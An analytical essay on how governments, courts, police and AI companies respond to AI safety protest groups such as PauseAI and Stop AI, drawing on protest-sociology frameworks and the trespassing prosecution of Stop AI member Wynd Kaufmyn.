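# How states and firms neutralize protest, and what that means for AI safety activism

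## AI safety protest and what it means to neutralize it

AI safety protest is organized public pressure on governments and AI companies to slow, restrict or stop the development of the most capable AI systems. Protesters believe these systems could escape human control and do catastrophic harm, including human extinction. They march, block doorways, write open letters and lobby legislators, and some object from inside the companies. Their targets are the regulators, legislatures and frontier labs whose decisions they try to change. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

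Instead of giving in, the target of a protest can call the police, sue, hire its critics, accept a mild rule in place of a strict one, or spend money on elections. If the response lowers the pressure and the protest's main demand goes unmet, the target has neutralized the protest. Sociologists developed most of the concepts for analyzing this by studying older movements. The concepts apply fairly well to AI, though the AI movement is so small and new that many cases are hard to classify.

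### The groups

Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, its first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, and a year later it coordinated protests in thirteen countries ahead of an AI summit in Seoul. The name came from an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the institute is now the group's largest single funder. PauseAI Global, the federation of national chapters, wants development of the most powerful systems to pause "until binding international safety standards are in place", and says explicitly that it does not want a permanent stop. Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training, leads PauseAI US, a separate organization. PauseAI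 US rules out breaking the law, and Elmore combines demonstrations with meetings in Congress.

That rule led to the founding of Stop AI in 2024. Its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, had both been involved in PauseAI and wanted civil disobedience; "I kicked them out", Elmore told Goldman. Stop AI demands a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work) and wants the US government to shut OpenAI down. Its members have protested repeatedly at OpenAI's offices, leading to arrests. Neither founder still belongs to the group, which five people now lead together.

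Three other organizations rely mainly on lobbying and publicity rather than street protest. ControlAI has campaigned in London since at least autumn 2023 for a ban on superintelligence (AI that exceeds people at nearly everything), focusing on legislators and public opinion. Encode, which Sneha Revanur started in 2020 as a teenager, lobbies for AI laws in US states and in Washington. The Midas Project, which Tyler Johnston founded in 2024, tracks AI companies' safety promises and publicizes the ones they break.

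Stop the AI Race is the name of a series of protest marches in San Francisco. The first, in March 2026, drew nearly 200 people, including academics and former lab employees, who walked from Anthropic's headquarters to the offices of OpenAI and xAI. They wanted the companies to commit publicly to a joint pause in development by all the leading labs. Dada (2026) noted in *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* that none of the companies had replied publicly. A second march in July drew about 400 people.

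London has the longest series of turnout figures. Joseph Miller told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that only he and Alistair Stewart came to the first PauseAI UK protest in 2023. About 60 people came to Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 at a joint march past the offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta in February 2026. Around 1,000 people attended a PauseAI rally on November 21 that year, which the group called its largest yet, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026).

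Other protests overlap with these. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) describes a rally of about two dozen people outside OpenAI on October 20, 2026, part of a walkout across 50 US cities and campuses. The organizer was Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and labor unions had launched in August. On their signs, its supporters complained about data centers' water use and unelected technology companies. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* (2026) reports that a month later more than 100 people stood outside Anthropic on the day of its stock market debut and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems.

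### How a small protest can move a large target

A hundred people protesting on a sidewalk have no direct power over a company of that size. Any influence they have must depend on something the company or the government already cares about.

One such thing is the ability to carry on working. A blockade or an occupation disrupts the target's work for as long as it lasts, and the target can end the disruption either by conceding or by having the protesters removed. Stop AI has relied on disruption more than any other AI activist group. But frontier labs are hard to disrupt, because their staff can work elsewhere for a day and the computers that train the models are in data centers far from the offices.

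Protesters have more leverage over a lab's reputation, because the lab needs customers, investors, officials and above all scarce researchers to think well of it. They usually find a promise, show that the company broke it, and wait for someone whose opinion matters to react. In August 2025 PauseAI UK published a letter from more than 60 British politicians accusing Google DeepMind of failing to uphold its safety commitments. *Time*, which broke the story, established that the company had not let the UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, examine its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. Consumer boycotts also target reputation. One, QuitGPT, has reported millions of commitments to use AI tools less or not at all, but pledges are easy to make and it is hard to know how many people kept them.

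Votes matter to legislators as reputation matters to firms. A 2023 poll by ControlAI and YouGov found that 60% of the British public would endorse a global ban on AI smarter than humans, a result that circulated among activists in *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023). But people who endorse a ban in a poll won't necessarily vote on that basis. PauseAI's organizers recall that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them at a conference in February 2026 and then asked for more public support. Joseph Miller, now PauseAI UK's director, hopes to build that support. In *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026), he imagines 10,000 dedicated volunteers, with 20 in every constituency ready to email their member of Parliament and attend meetings together. When he wrote, he had about 20 volunteers who gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who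 would fairly reliably come when asked. He estimated that, with current funding, the chance of reaching 10,000 before AI transforms the economy was about 20%.

The last route is the threat of law. A bill can change a company's conduct well before it passes, because a firm that expects regulation has reason to adopt a version of the rules it finds acceptable. This is why campaigners put so much effort into legislators who hold no government office. By September 2026 more than 70 UK parliamentarians were pressing the Labour politician Andy Burnham to support international safeguards on superintelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026). This route also gives the target the most room to maneuver, because a weak law or a voluntary promise can satisfy the political demand for a strong law.

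In practice the routes reinforce each other. Several of the MPs who signed the letter about Google DeepMind spoke four months later in a parliamentary debate on AI safety that PauseAI UK had proposed.

### A test for neutralization

Neutralization means lowering the pressure a protest puts on its target without meeting the protest's main demand. The word describes an effect and doesn't imply wrongdoing. Opposing a campaign is lawful and common, and a company that asks the police to clear its entrance may only want its staff to be able to get to work. A protest has been neutralized only if the pressure fell, the target's response caused the fall, and the main demand was still unmet afterwards.

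The first check is hard because nobody measures pressure directly, and turnout, the obvious substitute, is unreliable. PauseAI said more than 300 people came to the London march of February 2026, while its partner Pull the Plug, a group concerned with the harms AI is already doing, estimated 500. Evans (2026), in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, counted 100 at the opening rally of what was apparently the same event, before the march set off. Miller calls his own side's figure highly uncertain because nobody could see the whole crowd from any one spot. He also thinks only around half of the crowd had come for PauseAI. So if one march is reported at 300 and the next at 200, the difference may come entirely from the counting. Sign-ups, donations, press coverage and the number of bills in progress are worth looking at alongside turnout.

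Movements can also shrink for reasons unrelated to their opponents, such as people getting tired, money running out or the news moving on. PauseAI UK's protest in February 2025 was conspicuously small, which Miller attributes to being busy around that time and putting much less work into it. Someone who looked only at the attendance, and knew of some company action that winter, could easily have concluded that the action caused the low turnout. Outside events can also make movements grow. Tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days in September 2026, after news of AI agents hacking companies and a widely reported warning of a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade.

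Whether a response neutralized a protest depends on how much pressure there would have been without it. A lawsuit could demoralize a group while the movement around it kept growing, and the growth would hide the damage. The ideal evidence would compare similar groups, only some of which the target had acted against, but AI protest offers few such comparisons. Miller has tried to judge his own organization's effect by comparing London's protests, which have been consistently larger, with those in other cities, but he concedes that "obviously there are a million confounders". Anyone who credits an arrest or a subpoena with ending a campaign has the same problem, usually with fewer cases to compare.

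The labs stayed silent about the protest in March 2026. Ignoring a protest is a sensible strategy for a company that expects it to fade, but about twice as many people marched in July. If the marchers had stayed home, it would have been nearly impossible to tell whether the labs' silence had worked or the movement had petered out on its own.

The third check separates neutralization from success, and it depends on fixing the main demand before the target responds. Otherwise a group can shrink its demand to fit whatever it was given and claim victory, or a critic can inflate the demand so that no concession counts. PauseAI's name is an unusual safeguard against shrinking the demand. Miller writes that there are large short-term incentives to water down the message, and that a name which states the policy helps the group resist them. The check also has to be run separately for each group, because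 a law that makes labs publish their safety plans might give Encode most of what it asked for but bring PauseAI little closer to its demand.

Rebuttal is harder to classify because it can appear to meet all three criteria for neutralization. Suppose a lab publishes convincing evidence that a feared danger is small, and people stop marching. The pressure has fallen, the lab caused it to fall, and there is no pause. But unlike protesters who go home because they fear a lawsuit, these protesters no longer want a pause, because evidence about the danger changed their minds. Public relations work falls somewhere between rebuttal and neutralization, so classifying it depends on whether the claims were true and whether they addressed the activists' actual argument.

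### Gamson's four outcomes

In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), the sociologist William Gamson studied 53 American groups that had challenged some authority between 1800 and 1945 and scored each on two questions. The first was whether the target came to recognize the group as a legitimate voice, by consulting it, negotiating with it, formally acknowledging it or giving its members positions. The second was whether the people the group spoke for gained what it had sought. The two answers combine into four outcomes, listed in the table below with possible examples from AI.

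| | Gains | No gains |
|---|---|---|
| **Recognition** | Full response: Encode and California's 2025 AI safety law | Co-optation: PauseAI UK's access to members of Parliament |
| **No recognition** | Gains without recognition: Google's early access for UK testers | Collapse: Stop AI |

Roughly four in ten of Gamson's groups collapsed and nearly as many won a full response. The mixed outcomes account for only about a fifth, so recognition and gains mostly came together or not at all. (Gamson's own name for gains without recognition was "preemption", which in American AI policy now means something different, a national law that overrides state ones.)

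All four AI placements are open to dispute. Encode, for example, was an official sponsor of SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, so it won both recognition and a gain. The law requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. But Encode had also sponsored SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, so it got only part of what it had sought.

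PauseAI UK sent a memo to every member of Parliament before the December 2025 debate and drafted some of the speeches. One member, Iqbal Mohamed, later tabled an amendment the group had proposed. This counts as recognition without gains under Gamson's scoring. But calling it co-optation seems too strong, because Mohamed was an ally, the government had conceded nothing, and there is no sign that access to Parliament made the group less outspoken.

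A couple of months after the critical letter, Google gave the UK AI Security Institute access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, before release. This may have been a concession, and so a gain without recognition, but the timing fits equally well with Google having always planned to provide access the next time. Even Miller, who has every reason to claim credit, only remarks on the timing.

Stop AI lost momentum in late 2025, when Kirchner disappeared after allegedly assaulting another of the group's leaders in an internal dispute. OpenAI and the courts had already acted against the group, but the dispute better explains the lost momentum, so the case fails the causal check for neutralization. The group may not have collapsed either, since it was still organizing protests at the labs' headquarters in April 2026.

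These placements are also tentative for a more general reason. Gamson scored groups whose challenges were over, and he had decades of historical work to draw on. Most of the AI groups are under four years old and still active. Gamson's table also records what happened to a group but not why, so a group that collapsed after police raids goes in the same cell as one that collapsed after a quarrel over money.

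### Earl's three distinctions

Jennifer Earl's *Tanks, Tear Gas, and Taxes* (2003) helps with the part that Gamson left out, the actions themselves. It argues that researchers had paid too little attention to what "repression" covers, and classifies repression along three dimensions.

The first distinction is whether the action uses force or channeling. Force includes arrests, beatings and military action. Channeling steers protest into milder forms through rules, permits, money or legal risk. The taxes in Earl's title are an example. An American charity has to limit its lobbying to keep its tax exemption, so many groups moderate themselves without police involvement. The second distinction is whether the agent is private or part of the state. Earl split state agents again into those with close ties to national leaders, such as an army, and those with looser ties, such as a city police force.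 The third is whether the action is open or covert. Three kinds of agent, two kinds of action and two degrees of visibility make twelve types in all.

For AI, private control matters most because the target of protest is so often a company. *Controlling Protest* (Earl 2004) suggests replacing "repression" with "the social control of protest", because the older word makes people think of states and coercion. Earl found that a good deal of research on private control already existed, for instance on vigilantes and violent countermovements, but that it was scattered across fields and under other names. A company that demands a critic's records through a lawsuit is engaging in private channeling that is open to view. If it secretly pays for a group that poses as independent, the channeling is private and covert. Outsiders may learn of it years later or never, so the known cases probably undercount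 the covert ones.

The categories overlap in real cases. A judge barred Reichstadter from OpenAI's premises after an earlier arrest, and in December 2025 he was in San Francisco County Jail for allegedly violating the order. The order was channeling, because it attached a legal risk to one place and left him free to protest elsewhere, while jailing him was force. Everyone who acted on him directly worked for the state, but the premises they were protecting belonged to a private company.

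## How police and courts control protest

Police control a protest while it is happening, and courts restrict the protesters afterwards, sometimes for years, through release conditions, trials and sentences. Sociologists have good terms for what police do, but these only partly fit the AI arrests, because so far the courts appear to have restricted AI protesters more than the police have.

### Three styles of policing

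McPhail, McCarthy and Schweingruber (1997), in *The Policing of Mass Demonstration in Contemporary Democracies*, compared how American police handled demonstrations in the 1960s and the 1990s on five dimensions: respect for protest rights, tolerance of disruption, communication with protesters, use of arrests and use of force. They called the older style escalated force and the newer one negotiated management. Patrick Gillham (2011), in *Securitizing America*, added a third style, strategic incapacitation, and three more dimensions: surveillance, information sharing and control of space.

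| | Escalated force (before the 1970s) | Negotiated management (1970s to 1990s) | Strategic incapacitation (since about 2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Protest rights** | Police ignore them | A stated top priority | Only for those who accept police terms |
| **Disruption** | Low tolerance | High tolerance, if arranged beforehand | Police alone decide what to allow |
| **Communication** | Little or none | Open and two-way | One-way, and only with some groups |
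| **Arrests** | Frequent | Last resort | Selective, sometimes before any crime |
| **Force** | High | Last resort | Selective, with "less lethal" weapons |
| **Surveillance** | Moderate | Low | Extensive, and live during the event |
| **Information sharing** | Moderate | Low | Extensive between agencies, plus active press management |
| **Control of space** | Local, in reaction to events | Local, planned ahead | Extensive and planned ahead |

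Under escalated force, police refused to talk to demonstrators before or during a protest. As a result, they often misread what a crowd was doing and used more force than necessary. They sometimes beat people instead of arresting them, and occasionally killed them.

Negotiated management relies on permits. Organizers apply for one and agree with police on the time, the place and what will happen, including any symbolic lawbreaking. They may even arrange the arrests, so that people who want to go to jail for their cause can do so in an orderly way. Because the permit process gives police most of the information they need, they have little reason to spy.

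Strategic incapacitation starts with police sorting protesters into two groups, which Gillham calls "contained" and "transgressive". Contained protesters are usually older people whom police already know, and who use legal tactics, negotiate and want something for themselves. Transgressive protesters are usually younger and unpredictable, have more abstract demands and don't negotiate. Police protect the rights of contained protesters who follow police rules, and try to keep transgressive protesters from disrupting anything. For example, after a march without a permit in Washington in September 2001, police used portable barricades to pen in several hundred people, a few dozen of them self-described anarchists. Police held the group for two hours, then explained the terms of release to legal observers rather than to the people in the pen.

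Groups that cooperate with police can also be denied a march. United for Peace and Justice, an antiwar coalition, negotiated for months with New York police over a march past the United Nations in February 2003. It expected 50,000 to 100,000 people. The police and the mayor refused to allow a march anywhere in the city and offered a stationary rally instead. They cited the risk of terrorism, though they had no intelligence of a threat to this event, and a judge agreed with them.

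### Why police changed their methods

The first change, away from escalated force, followed the unrest of the 1960s and heavy press coverage of the police response. The protest researchers Soule and Davenport also point to the Kerner Commission's report on the urban riots and to two Supreme Court decisions. *Brandenburg v. Ohio* protected speech that advocates breaking the law unless it is likely to cause imminent lawbreaking, and *Watts v. United States* distinguished political exaggeration from real threats. Both decisions made it harder to treat angry speech as a crime. According to The Marshall Project's *Why So Many Police Are Handling the Protests Wrong* (2020), many departments tried negotiated management in the 1980s and 1990s.

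That approach failed in Seattle, where the World Trade Organization was due to open a meeting on November 30, 1999. Labor unions had a permit for a large march, which police could plan for in the usual way. But other activists had announced that they would shut the meeting down by blocking the streets around it. They worked in small self-governing teams, so no leader could make promises on behalf of the rest, and no city would have given them a permit for the blockade. They succeeded for a full day. *Legal Control and Resistance* attributes this to inventive tactics, the huge number of people in the streets and disorder among the police. The city responded with tear gas, a curfew, a downtown zone closed to protest and hundreds of arrests, which was close to a return to escalated force. The police chief announced his resignation a week later.

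Police elsewhere concluded that negotiation works only with people who want a deal. By 2004 the National Lawyers Guild, which had sent legal observers to demonstrations for 35 years, judged that police had shifted from reacting to lawbreaking to pre-empting it. The trade summit in Miami in November 2003 is probably the clearest example. Days beforehand, at police request, the city banned public gatherings of eight or more people lasting over 30 minutes without a permit. Officers then arrested suspected troublemakers before they had done anything, along with accredited reporters, bystanders, and union members and students on their way to permitted events. Courts set bail high. Most of those arrested spent the night in custody and went free with all charges dropped. Gillham argues that police in such cases often don't intend to prosecute. Even without a prosecution, an arrest keeps a person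 off the streets during the summit.

The September 11 attacks in 2001 sped up this change, though Gillham dates its start to the two years before them. In *Rubber ball grenades and robocops*, the sociologist Lesley Wood also points to rising inequality, closer international ties between police forces and a growing defense industry as causes, and says that police forces heard strategic incapacitation promoted as "best practice". These all happened at around the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each mattered.

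### How well the three periods hold up

The evidence for the first change is much better than for the second. In *Describing and Accounting for the Trends in US Protest Policing*, Rafail, Soule and McCarthy (2012) wrote that claims about a decline in coercive policing, including some that McCarthy had helped to make, rested on "rather unsystematic observation". They examined whether police came, made arrests and used force at 15,965 US protests between 1960 and 1995. Repressive policing declined overall, but the police response also depended on who was protesting (including whether Black Americans had initiated the protest), against whom and by what means. The weight of these factors changed over time.

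Their data stop four years before the Seattle protests, so they can't show whether strategic incapacitation replaced negotiated management. Gillham's evidence for that shift comes from illustrative cases, mostly summits, party conventions and large antiwar marches where police expected trouble. Police may treat thirty people protesting outside an office quite differently.

In *21st Century strategies for policing protest* (2014), Geron, a Dallas police lieutenant, compared how four cities dealt with the Occupy camps of 2011, which protested against economic inequality. He found little traditional negotiated management in any of them, as Gillham would predict, though Gillham was an adviser on the thesis, so this isn't a fully independent test. But the results differed a lot. Oakland's divided leadership and militarized police contributed to a chaotic and violent response, while Portland and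 Dallas adapted as they went along and had what Geron considered generally positive experiences.

Other researchers don't accept that negotiated management ended. Reynolds-Stenson (2017) still described it as the current American approach, under which departments train officers to stay neutral about a protest's cause, even if officers sometimes fall short. The force that many departments used against protesters in 2020 closely resembled the force police used in the 1960s. It seems more accurate to treat the three models as styles that police choose between, depending on the city and the crowd, than as successive periods.

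### The arrests of AI protesters

Stop AI began blocking OpenAI's doors in San Francisco in October 2024. Its members already faced charges when they returned on Saturday, February 22, 2025, when the offices were closed. According to KQED, Reichstadter locked the handles of the front door together with a steel chain, and he and others sat down in front.

The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* gives the fullest account of the police response, though it is the prosecution's account. OpenAI called 911 and asked for the protesters' removal. Officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused, so the officers cited them and cut the chain. If this account is right, the police response was close to negotiated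 management in most respects, because officers offered a lawful alternative, warned the protesters before acting and used arrest as a last resort. However, the police set the terms themselves, and nobody had arranged anything beforehand.

Police made a larger set of arrests on August 10, 2026, in the Gallup Building in Washington, where OpenAI has its lobbying office. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026), which drew on the police incident report, reports that more than 30 student activists occupied the lobby in a protest organized by QuitGPT and the climate group Sunrise Movement. They held signs such as "OpenAI bought my Senator". After two hours police entered, arrested 13 people for unlawful entry and took them to three stations.

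The arrest of 13 people out of 30 may reflect the protesters' own choices rather than the selective policing of strategic incapacitation. Raya Gupta, one of the organizers, said that her friends "chose to risk arrest", and activists often decide beforehand who will stay when police order everyone out. Two hours is also a fairly long time to leave people in a private lobby. Police may have split the group between stations to isolate people, or because the stations were short of room.

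Police arrested protesters from two different groups on November 19, 2026, the day of Anthropic's stock market debut. In San Francisco, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026), they arrested around four people at a rally of more than 100 outside the company's headquarters. In New York, according to Wilkins's *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* (2026), they arrested at least four people at the Nasdaq site in Times Square, where protesters from Stop Funding Billionaires had rushed to block the front door. The group's main complaint was that the share sale would expose workers' pension savings to an AI bubble, though one of the people arrested also called for a freeze on reckless AI development.

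Police in New York moved quickly, and so tolerated less disruption than police in Washington had. The San Francisco figures fit either of the newer styles, because a low arrest rate could mean that officers were patient with nearly everyone or that they picked out a few people they considered disruptive. To tell which, one would need to know what the four people arrested had done, what warning they got and whether police had talked to the organizers.

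Gillham's two types of protester don't fit Stop AI very well either. The group should count as transgressive because its demand for a permanent ban is very abstract and its tactics are illegal. But Wynd Kaufmyn, the member whose case went furthest in court, was a retired teacher in her late sixties, and the day before police arrested Reichstadter at OpenAI, he announced on social media that he would go back there. Police had little need to guess what these people would do. PauseAI US, which rules out lawbreaking, is much closer to the contained type, except that it isn't seeking anything specifically for its own members.

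None of these reports describes tear gas, mass detention or arrests before a protest began. They contain little about surveillance or information sharing, which police usually don't disclose, so the comparison with strategic incapacitation lacks much of the evidence that would matter most.

### The prosecution of Wynd Kaufmyn

Kaufmyn had taught at City College of San Francisco for about 40 years. The district attorney charged her with four misdemeanors for her part in the February 2025 blockade: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and failing to disperse. Her co-defendants, Reichstadter and Kirchner, faced charges that also covered other protests at OpenAI.

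All three readily admitted that they had blocked the company. They wanted a trial because it would give them an audience, and Stop AI said it would be the first time a jury considered the extinction threat from AI. In early November 2025, a member of the defense team served OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a subpoena to testify at the trial while he was on stage at a San Francisco theater. The subpoena made national headlines, and Altman's lawyers asked the court to throw it out. On November 21, Judge Maria Evangelista left that decision to whichever judge would preside over the trial.

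Kirchner missed the hearing that day, and Evangelista issued a warrant for his arrest. OpenAI locked down its offices the same day over threats that the authorities believed Kirchner had made. Two weeks later police arrested Reichstadter at OpenAI for allegedly breaking the order to stay away, and KQED found that he was being held without bond. The trial, due to begin the next day, was moved to late January and was then delayed again.

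When Kaufmyn's trial finally opened in 2026, she became the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. Her supporters held a press conference on the steps of City Hall, but the only news outlet that came was Gazetteer SF, which published *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. The court had quashed the Altman subpoena in December. Kaufmyn hoped to issue it again, but whether she could depended on her main argument, the necessity defense.

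### The necessity defense

Necessity excuses a crime if the defendant committed it to prevent something worse. The standard example is breaking into a cabin to survive a blizzard. California's model jury instruction requires the defendant to show that six things are more likely true than not:

- She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else.
- She had no adequate legal alternative.
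- Her actions did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided.
- She actually believed that the act was necessary.
- A reasonable person would have believed so too.
- She had not substantially contributed to the emergency.

Kaufmyn could easily meet some of these requirements. Her sincerity was hardly in doubt, she hadn't helped to build the technology, and blocking a door does little harm compared with human extinction. She believed there was a credible risk of extinction "within the next one to three years", but courts usually have in mind emergencies that leave no time to do anything else.

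The second element was harder to meet because the police had pointed to a legal alternative a few feet away, and other AI groups were holding permitted marches and lobbying legislators at the time. Kaufmyn could reply that these hadn't worked and that time was short, but nearly anyone who loses a political argument can say the same, and courts are wary of letting people break the law whenever they lose one.

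In my reading of the elements the weakest link is the one between the act and the harm.

 

Someone can accept that AI could kill everyone and still doubt that chaining an office on a Saturday, when it was closed until Monday, would prevent it. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about AI, testified as an expert witness at the trial. An expert like Russell can help a jury decide whether the danger is real, but that doesn't establish that this blockade was necessary to avert it. The protesters' best answer is that blockades work indirectly, by drawing attention until the government acts. American courts have tended to reject that kind of argument. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a case about protesters who had obstructed a tax office over US policy in El Salvador, a federal appeals court held that people who break a law other than the one they object to can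 never claim necessity. The decision doesn't bind California's courts, but its reasoning applies fairly directly to Stop AI.

The defense also affects what a jury gets to hear. Defendants can call witnesses about extinction if the judge allows it; otherwise the dangers of AI become largely irrelevant and the trial is about what the defendants did. This is why Kaufmyn tied the Altman subpoena to the defense, saying that if it were allowed, it would be "more than appropriate" for Altman to take the stand. Russell's appearance shows that the court let in at least some evidence of this kind. According to ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), an Israeli news report, the jury wasn't persuaded that one defendant's fear justified breaking the law. That suggests the jurors weighed the argument in some form, though it doesn't establish that the judge formally instructed them on necessity.

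### Verdict and sentence

The jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts in June 2026. Brooke Jenkins, the district attorney, said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can "endanger public safety as a means to an end", and praised the police for accommodating the protest fairly. Her case didn't depend on whether Kaufmyn was right about AI. The protesters could have made the same speeches from the sidewalk, but they chose to lock somebody else's door. This argument is strong, and it would apply equally to people who chained a door for a cause Kaufmyn disliked.

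Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the count of interfering with a business, although the defendants had always admitted to interfering with OpenAI's business. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, attributed the dismissal to "first amendment issues", according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*.

Her sentence was 14 days in jail, plus fines and fees that she could work off with 128 hours of community service. Each day in jail counted as two, so she would serve seven days, which is why some news reports gave 14 days and others gave seven. She had faced up to a year and had guessed she would get about 30 days. She entered jail on August 14. International Business Times UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) called her the first person believed to have gone to jail for an anti-AI protest. Reichstadter had been in the same jail eight months earlier,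 so it would be more accurate to call her the first to serve a sentence for such a protest.

San Francisco has treated other protesters more harshly. Jenkins charged seven people with felony conspiracy over a blockade of the Golden Gate Bridge, while others from the same protest did community service and had their cases dismissed. The jury deadlocked on the felony charges, and the judge sentenced the defendants to 30 days in jail for misdemeanors. 48 Hills, a local news site critical of the prosecution, called this unheard of for nearly any nonviolent misdemeanor in the city. The longer sentence isn't surprising, since blocking a bridge strands far more people than blocking an office on a weekend, but the comparison gives no reason to think that prosecutors singled out AI protesters.

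The court also ordered Kaufmyn to stay at least 20 yards away from OpenAI's headquarters, which may restrict her more than the week in jail. Police had told her she could lawfully protest on the sidewalk, and the prosecution had relied on that alternative. The sidewalk was a few feet from the door, so the order seems to rule it out. Mishaan said she would challenge the order. Courts commonly keep people away from a place where they have offended, and Reichstadter's return to OpenAI gave the court some reason to expect more blockades. But an order like this also stops lawful protest at the address that matters most to the group. In Gillham's terms, the judge's order is selective control of space, planned in advance.

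### Climate protesters in Britain

British legislators have written new laws with disruptive protesters in mind. The Public Order Act 2023 made it a crime in England and Wales to "lock on", or attach people or objects to each other, to buildings or to land in a way that can cause serious disruption. The maximum penalty was six months in prison when the act passed. Chaining an AI company's doors in London could well qualify. The act also set maximum sentences of three years for protest tunnels and one year for interfering with key national infrastructure such as roads, railways and power stations. Data centers weren't on the original list, but ministers can add to it. Courts can also impose "serious disruption prevention orders" that bar repeat offenders from particular places for up to two years. These resemble the orders against Stop AI's members, but they can cover much more than one building.

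The longest sentences came from an earlier law, a 2022 act that put the old offense of public nuisance into statute with a maximum of ten years. In July 2024 a judge used it to imprison Roger Hallam, a founder of Just Stop Oil, for five years, and four others for four years each, for planning to block the M25 motorway around London. The Court of Appeal reduced all five sentences in March 2025, Hallam's to four years. His reduced sentence was still about a hundred times as long as Kaufmyn's. The M25 protests held up enormous numbers of drivers over four days, which explains only part of the gap. The rest comes from the law and from how British judges now treat people who plan mass disruption.

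British judges have also limited what defendants can argue. In October 2023 two young men sprayed orange paint over the Radcliffe Camera, a historic library building in Oxford. Just Stop Oil (2026) says that Judge Gledhill excluded two defenses before the trial: that a conviction would disproportionately interfere with their right to protest, and that they believed the owner would have consented to the damage. He also indicated that he could suspend their sentences if they pleaded guilty, and warned that a conviction at trial might mean prison. They received suspended sentences in September 2026, almost three years after the protest. Judges routinely reward guilty pleas because they save court time. But such an offer also means that activists who want a public hearing, as Stop AI's did, risk a harsher sentence by going to trial.

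Juries sometimes acquit protesters. Just Stop Oil (2025) reported that in October 2025 a jury in Salisbury unanimously acquitted three people of damaging a protected monument and causing a public nuisance over the spraying of Stonehenge with orange cornstarch powder.

A University of Bristol team led by Oscar Berglund compared arrests of climate and environmental protesters across countries in 2024. Police made arrests at about 17% of such protests in Britain and 20% in Australia, compared with a global average below 7%. These figures don't necessarily show that British police are stricter, because groups like Just Stop Oil set out to get arrested. A country where activists favor blockades will have a high arrest rate even if its police are patient. A fair comparison would look at similar protests in each country, such as sit-ins of the same length on the same kind of road.

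### Participation after the arrests

An arrest can reduce protest by removing people while they are in custody or under an order, and it may also frighten them or others out of taking part later. For Stop AI, there is some evidence of the first effect and not much of the second. The order to stay away from OpenAI didn't deter Reichstadter, but jail did stop him for a while. Kaufmyn said she was undeterred and would keep organizing from jail. About 20 people came to City Hall on the morning her trial opened, and about 20 came when she announced her sentence.

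After the sentencing, Kaufmyn said that Stop AI would shift its focus from OpenAI to San Francisco's legislators, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". She said the shift had begun before the court barred her from the area, which suggests that the court orders did not cause it. If they had, this would be a good example of neutralization, since OpenAI would have lost its most persistent protesters without conceding anything.

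The sentence also brought her more attention than the trial's opening had. News outlets in Britain and Israel covered it, and she spoke by phone from jail on the American news program Democracy Now! (*AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*). She warned listeners about extinction, as well as surveillance, job losses and the war in Gaza. Some listeners may have become more sympathetic to Stop AI, but the coverage alone isn't evidence that they did.

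AI protest as a whole kept growing. The San Francisco marches roughly doubled in size between March 2026, before Kaufmyn's conviction, and July, after it. The arrests in Washington came four days before she went to jail. But the marchers were acting legally, so her sentence gave them little to fear. It would matter most to people considering joining a blockade.

Just Stop Oil shows how hard it is to judge the effect of much heavier sentences. It ended its campaign of disruption in spring 2025, when several of its members were in prison. The group said it had won because the Labour government had adopted its original demand to stop licensing new oil and gas projects. Long sentences may also have made it hard to find people willing to take the same risks, and the timing is consistent with either explanation or both.

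Most people deterred by a sentence never turn up to protest, so interviews with defendants won't settle whether sentences deter. Researchers could test this better by asking a group's supporters, before a trial and again after the sentence, whether they would risk arrest, and then checking who did. Stop AI is too small for this to show much, but PauseAI UK's tens of thousands of sign-ups would be enough to measure how willing people are to attend even a lawful protest after a well-publicized arrest.

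## Surveillance and the extremist label

Surveillance and stigma can affect many more people than courts can, because courts can punish only people who have broken a law. Police or a company can watch someone who has done nothing illegal, and talk of extremism can discourage people who have never been to a protest from joining one. Both are also harder to study than trials, since surveillance is usually secret and the people who stay away leave no record.

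### How stigma weakens a movement

Stigmatizing a movement means attaching a discrediting identity to it, so that people avoid it whatever they think of its arguments. In *Soft Repression* (2004), Myra Marx Ferree, a sociologist who studied women's movements in the United States and Germany, defined the term as silencing opposition without force. She argued that ordinary people, the press and private institutions do much of it, and she described three forms. Ridicule happens between individuals, when someone laughs at an activist instead of answering. Stigma attaches to the group's name. Silencing happens when the media and other institutions keep a movement's views out of public debate.

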